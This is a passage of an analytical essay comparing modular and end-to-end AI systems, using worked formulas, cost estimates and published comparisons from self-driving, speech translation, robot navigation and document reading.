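An explicit rule can help in such a situation if its condition still makes sense there. For example, a short program could have checked every test result in Gemini's output against the patient's record and rejected the invented ones. Vendrov's objection is stronger against long hand-written procedures than against a few checks of this kind.

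### When easier repair is worth lower performance

Suppose a decomposed system completes a share $d$ fewer of $N$ tasks a year, each worth $v$. It has $f$ faults a year, and each costs $L$ a day until engineers repair it. If they can trace the fault to a component, they repair it $T$ days sooner than they could repair a single system. If they can trace a share $q$ of faults, easier repair makes up for the lower performance when

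$$q\,f\,T\,L > d\,N\,v.$$

With a million tasks a year at £1 each, a gap of two percentage points costs £20,000 a year. If there are six faults a year, each costing £1,000 a day, and tracing a fault saves five days, the company saves £30,000 by tracing them all. It breaks even if it traces two-thirds of them. It would save only £9,600 if it traced 32%, which was GPT-5.6 Luna's best result in *ReCast*. Engineers who can replay steps should do better than a model that only reads the record.

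A company has more reason to use separate components when faults are expensive, when it must be able to withdraw data, or when its rules change more often than it could retrain a model. It has more reason to use a single system when that system performs much better, or when a better general model would soon replace the component that engineers had just repaired. The failures in the diagnosis and car-detection systems appeared only when the components ran together, so a company using separate components would still have to test the complete system after each replacement and can't count the whole cost of testing as a saving.

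## Self-driving cars: structured and end-to-end systems on the road

Driving is the fullest commercial test of structured and end-to-end designs, because a failure can kill someone and companies now run both on public roads. The two designs have also become more alike. The company with by far the longer driverless record trains its components together but checks the result separately.

### From chosen variables to learned ones

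*Behind the Innovation*, from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, divides the classic design into three stages. Perception locates other road users, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses the car's path. Waymo once used a separate model for each narrow task, such as detecting pedestrians or detecting that a light had turned green. In early systems of this kind, programmers also decided what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on.

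A list of variables like this reflects what people believe matters for driving. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that no such list is enough to make a good driver (*Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, trained one network for the whole driving task. From the start, it rejected the classic design, which its chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes as breaking the problem into components and largely engineering them by hand. Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities.

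Tesla later switched from explicit modules to an end-to-end system. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said the company had used modules because they were much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". A programmer would have to decide how long a car should wait behind a parked van before crossing into the other lane, and how much risk to an oncoming cyclist would justify waiting longer. A network can learn such trade-offs from the way people drive.

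Elluswamy gives a different reason from Sutton's, which is that Tesla had trouble writing the knowledge down at all. But Understanding AI reports that Tesla and Wayve also expect their simpler designs to win in the long run because of the bitter lesson.

### How well a structured predictor scales

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, tests part of that expectation. The predictor it studies uses the output of a perception system rather than camera images: the position, heading, speed and size of each road user over the past five seconds, together with road lines and the state of traffic lights. It predicts how eight road users, which can include the car itself, will move over the next 11 seconds.

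The researchers trained 84 versions, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The prediction loss fell steadily as computation $C$ grew, and the best fit had the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty,$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor. According to their estimates, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on 2.8 times as many examples. The best model for a given budget was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be. This is convenient, because a computer in the car has to run it.

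Models with lower loss also drove better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues tuned the models to follow a route and let each one drive for 30 seconds, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. At each step the model sampled 128 possible paths, and the system picked the one closest on average to the others, with an adjustment for progress along the route. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as computation increased, along a similar curve.

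This is good evidence that a component with a structured, human-readable input can keep improving with more computation. But because the simulation counts departures from human driving as failures, it can't show whether the larger models would drive better than people.

The floor $L_\infty$ matters more for the argument about design. Some of it must come from traffic itself, because nobody can predict other people perfectly. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that some may also come from the limited dataset, from repeated or overlapping examples, or from information lost at the interface with perception, but they leave the question open.

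The data processing inequality shows what a loss at the interface would mean. Let $X$ be everything the car's sensors and maps provide, $S$ the structured description extracted from it, and $Y$ the future movement. Write $H(Y\,|\,S)$ for the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $S$. A predictor that sees only $S$ cannot reduce its loss below that amount, so the interface raises the floor by

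$$\delta = H(Y\,|\,S) - H(Y\,|\,X) \ge 0.$$

Suppose a quarter of pedestrians at the kerb are looking at a phone. Half of them step into the road, compared with 10% of the others. A predictor that receives only a pedestrian's position, speed and size can do no better than assign a 20% chance of stepping out, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A predictor that also receives the direction of the pedestrian's gaze could reduce the average uncertainty to 0.60 bits. The first predictor cannot close this 0.12-bit gap by using more computation.

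In the notation used for Sutton's claim, an interface like this makes $K(C)$ flatten early. Developers could add gaze direction to the list, but they would then have to think of every other useful detail too. Alternatively, they can use training to determine what to pass on.

### Waymo's combined design

Waymo took the second course without giving up the list. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a model with three main parts:

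1. A *sensor fusion encoder* combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar. It produces a list of objects and their attributes, along with learned vectors that hold further information.
2. A *vision-language model*, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes may be physically clear, but this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.
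3. A *world decoder* uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, produce maps and generate possible paths for the car.

The first part is fast and measures distance precisely. The second contains more information about the world but is too slow to control the car from moment to moment. A separate validation layer checks the path before the car follows it. Tsui (2026) shows the same three-part model in *ML at Waymo*.

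Waymo trains the three parts jointly, so the encoder learns to put in its vectors whatever details improve the driving. In the pedestrian example, it could learn to include gaze direction without anyone specifying it.

Waymo keeps the explicit objects and road elements for other purposes. The validation layer uses them to check paths, a simulator to build realistic traffic efficiently, and an evaluation model called the Critic to judge how well the car drove.

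The full models are too large to run in a car. Waymo trains large "teacher" versions for driving, simulation and evaluation, then distils each one into a smaller "student". The student that drives the car has the same structure as its teacher, so distillation keeps the division into parts.

This design falls between a classic pipeline and a pure end-to-end system. Its parts train together and exchange vectors that no programmer designed, but it also has an explicit list of objects and a separate check, which a pure end-to-end system does without as it turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. He favours a few large components, but he says the field has not agreed on whether a single one would be better.

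This arrangement greatly reduces the trade-off between performance and transparency but doesn't remove it. Understanding AI explains that engineers can test the encoder by comparing its list with the objects actually in a scene. If a cyclist is missing from the list, they know to look for the fault in the encoder. But if the cyclist is on the list, they still don't know whether the decoder gave the cyclist any weight, because the decoder also acts on vectors that people can't read.

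The same article argues that the two camps exaggerate their differences. Without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's, and Waymo could remove the encoder if it stopped being useful. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though the author could not find out how it works. The author suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down their modularity because investors like the simpler story.

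### The case for a separate check

In August 2026 Waymo said that it would not merge everything into one network. But in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company agrees with much of the bitter lesson. It says that its many specialised modules became impossible to maintain as the service grew, and that fewer, larger models let data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. The maintenance problem also counts against the idea that small components are always easier to repair.

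Waymo calls its validation layer non-negotiable. The layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*).

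Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with 15 years of testing and be harder for newer rivals such as Tesla and Wayve to meet. Waymo published no measurements from its end-to-end trials, so outsiders can't tell how far those systems fell short or whether a larger model would have been good enough. Thirumalai's statement is still useful evidence about which designs developers adopt, because Waymo pays for its own crashes and has decided that a separate check is worth the cost.

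How much the check adds depends on how independent it is. Waymo describes it as a separate system, but one that also uses AI, including reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative models. According to the December account, the world decoder that proposes the paths also supplies signals for validating them. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the decoder may plan a path through that spot, and a validation layer that relies on the same list of objects will not detect the error. The layer protects best against bad plans based on correct perception of the road.

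A similar limit applies to the Critic. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the simulator and the driving model all derive from the same foundation model, so they could share a blind spot. Records of real drives help because they include crashes even when none of the models predicted them.

The check must also be very accurate to be usable. If a driving model proposes ten paths a second, it makes 36,000 proposals an hour. A check that wrongly rejects one good path in a million would interfere about once every 28 hours of driving, and one that wrongly rejects one in ten thousand would interfere about every 17 minutes. Unnecessary braking can itself cause a crash. This gives Waymo a reason to use learned models in the check, although a check that uses them is harder to verify than a few fixed rules.

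Comma.ai's add-on driver-assistance system has a more conventional safety layer. According to a reader of Understanding AI, the system uses end-to-end training for its camera-based driving, and a separate processor called Panda checks the data passing between the system and the car. The reader said that only Panda needs hardware-level validation, so the rest can run on hardware built like a smartphone. This is the advantage of making the safety component small and specifying it exactly. But a human driver still supervises Comma's system, so its safety requirements are less demanding than Waymo's.

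### What the safety records show

Waymo has by far the longer record. In September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The company counts crashes regardless of fault. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers.

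The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. In Waymo's data to March 2026, covering about 221 million miles, the reduction was 94%, or 47 crashes. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Chance can easily shift a count that small, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, though even 82% would be a large improvement.

These are the company's own analyses, but others have examined some of the evidence. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Quartz adds that the research includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It also cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

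A check against traffic laws also does not guarantee lawful driving. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that two US safety agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

Tesla's record is shorter and harder to interpret. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a human safety monitor in each car. According to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, the news site Electrek used reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to estimate that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Waymo's rate was one every 98,000 miles.

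On that measure Waymo also looks worse than people, since Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one minor crash every 229,000 miles. But Waymo's figures imply one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 for human drivers. The two measures disagree because they count different things. Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, and Tesla's total includes a collision between a bus and a stationary robotaxi, while people often don't report minor crashes. NHTSA also changed its reporting rules after June 16, 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so counts from before and after that date may not be comparable.

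Tesla has since removed the monitors from some cars. In July 2026 it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's comparison, a driver would have about a 24% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, so the claim is weak evidence of safety even if "notable" includes every injury.

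MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports that Tesla's total was close to two million miles by the end of September. Serious injuries are so rare that this is still too few miles to show that Tesla's rate is below the human benchmark. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 13 million miles without a serious injury.

Tesla introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in September 2026. Cybercabs were in eight crashes in their first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

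The much larger amount of data on Tesla's customers can't fill the gap. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system has 1.74 million active subscriptions, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little about what caused the crashes.

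Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, calculates in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes with the supervised system have grown faster than the miles driven. But city driving rose from 36% to 42% of those miles, and a shift to more difficult roads would raise the crash rate even if the software had not changed.

### Why the records can't settle the argument about design

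Waymo's better record doesn't show that its architecture is better, because the two services differ in almost everything else as well:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Google project begun in 2009 | Robotaxi rides since June 2025 |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Remote staff | Typically advise the software | Can drive the car |
| Driverless miles | Over 270 million by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 |
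| Service area | 13 metropolitan areas | Six cities in Texas and Florida |
| Hours and roads | All day and night | Not yet all day, on faster roads or in all weather |

Waymo operates on a much larger scale than Tesla. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone, according to the state regulator's count cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, although nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger. Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin by October, up from fewer than 40 a month earlier, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*. Waymo's larger fleet gives it more rare events to learn from, which would improve its driving under either architecture.

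Sensors alone might explain much of any difference in safety. Thirumalai says that Waymo's models were far better at perception with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them left out. Either a structured or an end-to-end system could use all three sensors or cameras alone, and either could take Waymo's detailed maps as an input.

Remote help also complicates the crash counts. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which a remote operator was driving the Tesla, once into a metal fence and once into a construction barricade. These crashes count against Tesla's service, but they aren't evidence of how well its network drives. Remote operators may also have prevented crashes that the network would have caused.

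The pace of expansion is also poor evidence about design. Tesla plans to grow from hundreds of vehicles to millions, and may do so quickly because it builds its own cars and fits them with cheaper sensors. But Elluswamy acknowledged in October 2026 that the main obstacles were still technical, as ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports. He expected regulation to become the main one in the first half of 2027.

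A fair test of the validation layer would hold the car, sensors, maps and routes constant. Waymo could run much of this test without risk by simulating what would have happened if the car had followed the paths that the layer blocked on real roads. The results would show how many crashes the layer prevents and how often it stops a safe manoeuvre. Repeating the test with successive driving models would show whether the layer becomes less useful as the models improve. Waymo gives none of these figures in its December or August accounts.

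## Pipelines against single models in speech translation, robotics and document reading

Researchers have run pipelines and single models on the same tests in speech translation, robot navigation and document reading. This allows closer comparisons than in self-driving, where companies differ in so many ways that we can't use their safety records to isolate the effect of design. Researchers have reported a pipeline ahead in each of the three fields, but the reasons for the lead differ, and in speech translation it is now very small.

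### Speech translation

A speech translation pipeline, known as a cascade, uses a recogniser to transcribe the speech and a translation model to translate the transcript. A direct system translates the audio without writing a transcript. The newest direct systems are *speech language models*, which connect an audio encoder to a large language model so that the language model can take in sound as well as text.

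Direct systems seemed close to catching up with pipelines in 2022, when one team entered both designs in the evaluation campaign of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). *The YiTrans End-to-End Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2022 Offline Shared Task* (2022) reports that the team's direct system roughly equalled its pipeline from English into German and came within a point of it into Chinese, but did worse into Japanese. Large language models then gave pipelines a much better translation component. *KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025) reports that by 2024 every system in the campaign's offline track was a pipeline, and attributes this to the data available for each stage and the simplicity of the smaller tasks.

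Pipelines did best again in *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), which compared 12 pipelines with six speech language models and four speech models that contain no large language model. All the systems were built from models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered 13 language pairs. A learned metric scored the translations out of 100. When two systems differ by two points on this metric, people agree with its ranking about 90% of the time.

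Papi and colleagues conclude that pipelines remain the most reliable overall, though the best speech language models can match or beat them in some settings. The table shows their scores on ordinary speech for the strongest single model, Qwen3-Omni. The middle column shows the best pipeline that translated with the same underlying language model, Qwen3.

| Test and direction | Qwen3-Omni | Best pipeline with Qwen3 | Best of the 12 main pipelines |
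|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 66.2 |

On four of the seven rows, the best of the 12 pipelines beat Qwen3-Omni by less than two points, but those four results came from three different pipelines. A team that knows what it will translate has the advantage of being able to choose a suitable recogniser, but it can also choose badly. Seamless was the recogniser in the best pipeline on CoVoST2, but the best pipeline using it scored only 36.6 on WMT, which uses noisy YouTube recordings.

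Comparing Qwen3-Omni with a pipeline that uses the same language model is fairer to the single model, because it removes most of the difference in translator quality. Qwen3-Omni wins five of the seven rows even when the pipeline can use a different recogniser for each test. Against a pipeline that always uses the popular recogniser Whisper, it wins all seven, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. This is the clearest case in the study of a single model doing better, though its developers had to do additional training to connect the audio encoder.

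Human judgements support pipelines less than the averages suggest. Five native speakers rated translations by one pipeline and one speech language model, Voxtral, with 60 items for each of eight language pairs. The pipeline averaged 81.7 and Voxtral 80.4. Almost all of that lead came from Italian into English, where the pipeline scored 90.4 and Voxtral 81.0. On the other seven pairs, both averaged 80.3. The judges did not rate Qwen3-Omni.

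A transcript omits the recogniser's uncertainty, which is a weakness when there is background noise. If a recogniser gives 60% to "fifteen" and 40% to "fifty", and the rest of the sentence makes "fifty" nine times as plausible, combining the two gives "fifty" a probability of about 86%. But the transcript contains only "fifteen", so the translator can't tell that the recogniser was unsure. Papi and colleagues found by inspection that recognisers often invented words in noisy recordings, and that the pipelines' language models then repeated or amplified the errors. Five of the six speech language models withstood noise at least as well as the pipelines. Passing on several candidates with their probabilities would preserve some of the lost information without merging the components.

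Pipelines did better on emotional speech than every speech language model except Qwen3-Omni, even though a transcript leaves out tone of voice. A direct system has access to the speaker's tone, but this helps only if the system has learned to use it.

Another advantage of pipelines was that replacing one component could fix a particular fault. On a test of occupations and gender, a pipeline of Whisper and the language model Gemma 3 scored 26.1% lower for female characters than for male ones. Replacing Gemma 3 with Tower+, a model specialised in translation, left the score for female characters 3.9% higher.

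IWSLT (2026) presented the findings of its latest campaign in July, and the entries again included both pipelines and single models. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that translates while the speaker is still talking. The team first kept its 2025 recogniser and changed only the translation stage, using the general model Qwen 3.5. From English into German, the score rose from 86.85 to 91.09 on a related learned metric but fell from 60.2 to 58.9 on a simpler metric that compares characters with a reference translation. A later version, which also had a new recogniser, scored 5.82 points higher than the 2025 system on the learned metric.

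This pipeline improved because a better general model became available and the team could put it straight into an existing role. But Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues also hope the work will show which components to combine into a speech language model later, so they may be using the pipeline partly to design its replacement.

Sharipov Ortega and Macháček (2026) entered a single model in the same track, described in *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation as CUNI Submission*. It has only one billion parameters and covers 25 languages, and they report that it translates better than baselines of similar size. The other team compared its system with its own earlier one, so the two reports don't show which design is ahead in 2026.

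### Finding objects in unfamiliar homes

Robot navigation once provided a much starker example. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested a modular system and an end-to-end system on a robot that had to find objects in six unfamiliar homes without a map. The modular system used learned components to recognise objects and decide where to explore, but kept the classical separation between mapping and path planning. The end-to-end system was a neural network that turned sensor readings directly into movements.

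The modular system succeeded 90% of the time in the real homes. The end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the homes. Gervet and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between simulated and real images. They also found that robots fail for different reasons in simulation than in real homes, so a good simulator score was a poor guide to performance in the homes.

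The data processing inequality, which counted against handoffs earlier, helps to explain why the modular system avoided this problem. Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $Q$ the distribution of simulated ones. Let $f$ turn an image into entries on a map, such as the position of a sofa. The *total variation distance* $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Applying $f$ to both can't increase it:

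$$d\big(f(P),\,f(Q)\big) \le d(P,Q).$$

Suppose the best possible detector could tell real from simulated images 99% of the time, but real from simulated map entries only 55% of the time. The distance is twice the accuracy minus one, so it is 0.98 for the images and 0.10 for the map. In any single decision, a planner that receives only the map would then make a given choice at most 10 percentage points more or less often in a real home than in simulation. For a network that receives the images, the limit is 98 points, which is almost no guarantee. Small differences can still add up along a route, and the map must be accurate. But developers can train the component that recognises sofas on ordinary photographs, without a robot.

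In this case the interface helped *because* it discarded information. The texture of a simulated carpet does not help a robot find a bed, and a network that had learned to rely on such details would fail in a real house.

However, the result is old and depends heavily on training in simulation. Many robotics developers now use *vision-language-action models*, which are general models pre-trained on images and text and extended to produce movements. The pre-training includes images of real rooms, and developers can train the model further on real demonstrations. Either change could remove much of the gap between simulation and the real world that made the 2022 network fail. Gervet and colleagues' 67-point margin therefore can't show that a separate mapper and planner would beat a current model.

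Some newer models use one network for both planning and control, while others still have a slower model choose the next step and a faster one control the motors. Speed is one reason for the split. If a motor needs 50 commands a second, the controller has 20 milliseconds for each. A large model that takes half a second could produce 25 commands at once, but by the time the robot carried out the last one, the image used to produce it would be about a second old. A small controller can react to newer images while the large model chooses the next step. Waymo similarly uses faster parts of its system, rather than its vision-language model, for moment-to-moment control.

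Splitting a robot's control system into a large model and a separate controller for speed does not necessarily provide the safety of an open agency. The large model may send the controller a readable instruction or a vector that nobody can read, and developers may train the two together or separately. To find out whether the split improves performance, researchers would need to start the split and single-model designs from the same pre-trained model, train them on the same demonstrations and test them in the same homes.

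### Reading documents

A document reader turns the image of a page into text, tables and formulas in the right order. One way is to give the whole page to a large general model and ask for its contents. A staged system first finds the regions of the page, such as headings, columns and tables, and then reads each one closely. MinerU2.5 uses the same small vision-language model for both stages. PaddleOCR-VL uses a separate component to find the regions and a model with 0.9 billion parameters to read them.

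On the benchmark OmniDocBench, researchers measure errors in the text by *edit distance*, the share of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the output. *MinerU2.5* (2025) compares the system with five general models on nine kinds of page:

| Type of page | MinerU2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of the five general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 5.4% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
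| Textbooks | 5.0% | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| Financial reports | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Slides | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Exam papers | 6.8% | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| Notes | 11.6% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Books | 3.3% | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| Academic papers | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Magazines | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

MinerU2.5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven of the nine document types. But at least one general model did better than MinerU2.5 on four types, and another equalled it on exam papers, so the staged system's advantage is mainly its consistency. This mattered most on newspapers, where two of the general models, GPT-4o and the much larger InternVL3.5, got more than 60% of the text wrong, probably because the pages have small print in many columns.

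The older pipeline from the same project shows that dividing the work into stages is not enough. Its error rate on academic papers was 2.3%, slightly better than MinerU2.5's, but it was 42% on slides and 40% on magazines. Keeping the stages but replacing the tools within them with a trained vision-language model reduced both figures to about 3%. Keeping the stages is compatible with the bitter lesson.

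*PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) reports a larger lead on an earlier version of the benchmark. Its average edit distance over text, formulas, tables and reading order was 0.115, compared with 0.238 for Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with about 80 times as many parameters, and 0.316 for GPT-4o.

The newest scores date from March 2026. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) reports that the largest version of PaddleOCR-VL scored 92.62 on OmniDocBench 1.5, where higher is better, and MinerU2.5 scored 90.67. PaddleOCR-VL also used 21% fewer image tokens. The paper reports that PaddleOCR-VL beat both general models and other specialised ones.

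These are the developers' own comparisons, and companies have since replaced the general models tested in 2025. The staged systems also had specialised training, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of separate stages. A fair test would have one model, with the same training, read each page both in stages and in a single step. Papi and colleagues partly controlled for this by using one language model for both designs. The staged systems still led in March, but that lead may not hold against the strongest general models released since.

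### Four explanations for a pipeline's lead

A pipeline might lead because examples of the complete task are scarce, because each stage has abundant data, or because little of value disappears at the interface. A simple formula combines the three. Suppose a component's error falls with the square root of the number of training examples. Let the two stages train on $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples and the single model on $n$, and let $\delta$ be the error caused by information lost at the interface:

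$$E_{\text{pipeline}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{k}{\sqrt{n_2}} + \delta, \qquad E_{\text{single}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With invented figures of $k = 10$, a million examples for each stage and $\delta = 0.5\%$, the pipeline's error is 2.5%. A single model has an error of 10% with 10,000 complete examples and matches the pipeline's error at 160,000, still far fewer than the million for each stage. If every data set keeps growing, the pipeline's error approaches 0.5% and the single model's approaches zero. The formula favours the single model by treating a complete example as no harder to learn from than an example of one stage.

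Scarcity of data for the complete task is an explanation that fits the history of speech translation well, because recordings with transcripts and texts with translations are both more common than recordings with translations. It also fits the navigation study, where developers used simulation because real robot experience is expensive to collect. It fits document reading less well, because software can easily produce complete examples by turning existing text into any number of page images.

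*Reassessing Speech Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Dauvet, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied ten less common languages with roughly 10 to 30 hours of data or slightly more, and found that the latest large language models may struggle with them. A pipeline may struggle too if its recogniser has had little training in the language. Data scarcity therefore helps a pipeline only when its separate stages have more data than the complete task.

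The Valencia team that entered IWSLT in 2026 could gain four points by replacing its translator because abundant data was available for each stage. But a single model can have the same advantage. Qwen3-Omni is built on a language model that learned from huge amounts of text, so its developers did not need to teach it translation from recordings alone. In the formula, pre-training acts like a large increase in $n$. Papi and colleagues found that speech language models pre-trained on speech tended to do better than those that had speech added later. This supports the account, although the models also differed in other ways.

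The quality of the interface varies much more between the fields. A transcript loses very little in a quiet room but a great deal in a noisy one. A navigation map removes details that would mislead the planner, so $\delta$ could be negative for a robot trained in simulation. In a staged document reader, the component that reads a region still receives the original pixels. The letters in one column rarely depend on those in another, so cutting up the page does little harm unless the first stage misses a region or puts the regions in the wrong order.

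More training data does not remove limits on cost and speed. When a model compares every part of an image with every other part, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. A page of 5,000 tokens takes 25 million comparisons in each layer, but splitting it into ten regions of 500 tokens reduces the total to 2.5 million. This saving lets a small model read fine print at high resolution. Larger models will not remove the saving, although it could matter less to customers if computation becomes cheaper.

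In speech translation, pipelines have no clear efficiency advantage over single models. Papi and colleagues found that the single model Qwen3-Omni and the pipelines built on Aya, their strongest translation model, were among the slowest systems, taking 27 to 34 times as long as the simple speech models. Voxtral, another single model, was far faster than either. In 2025 the KIT team used a pipeline for offline translation but a single speech language model for a track in which the system had to follow various instructions, because it considered a separate pipeline for each task inefficient.

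People who cite these cases in defence of decomposed designs therefore need to say which cause they are relying on. The lead in speech translation came largely from data. It has narrowed to less than the two points that people can reliably notice, and it reversed in most tests with the same language model. The navigation result depended on a problem with simulated images that newer training methods may have solved. The lead in document reading has a better chance of lasting because part of it comes from cost, but the stages that help with reading print would not necessarily help with a task whose parts depend on one another.

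The speech results also give a rough estimate of how much performance a system loses by keeping an interface that people can read. With the same language model and the best recogniser for each test, the pipeline was never more than 1.4 points behind Qwen3-Omni, and it produced a transcript that someone could check against the recording. With Whisper as the recogniser on every test, it was up to 3.6 points behind.
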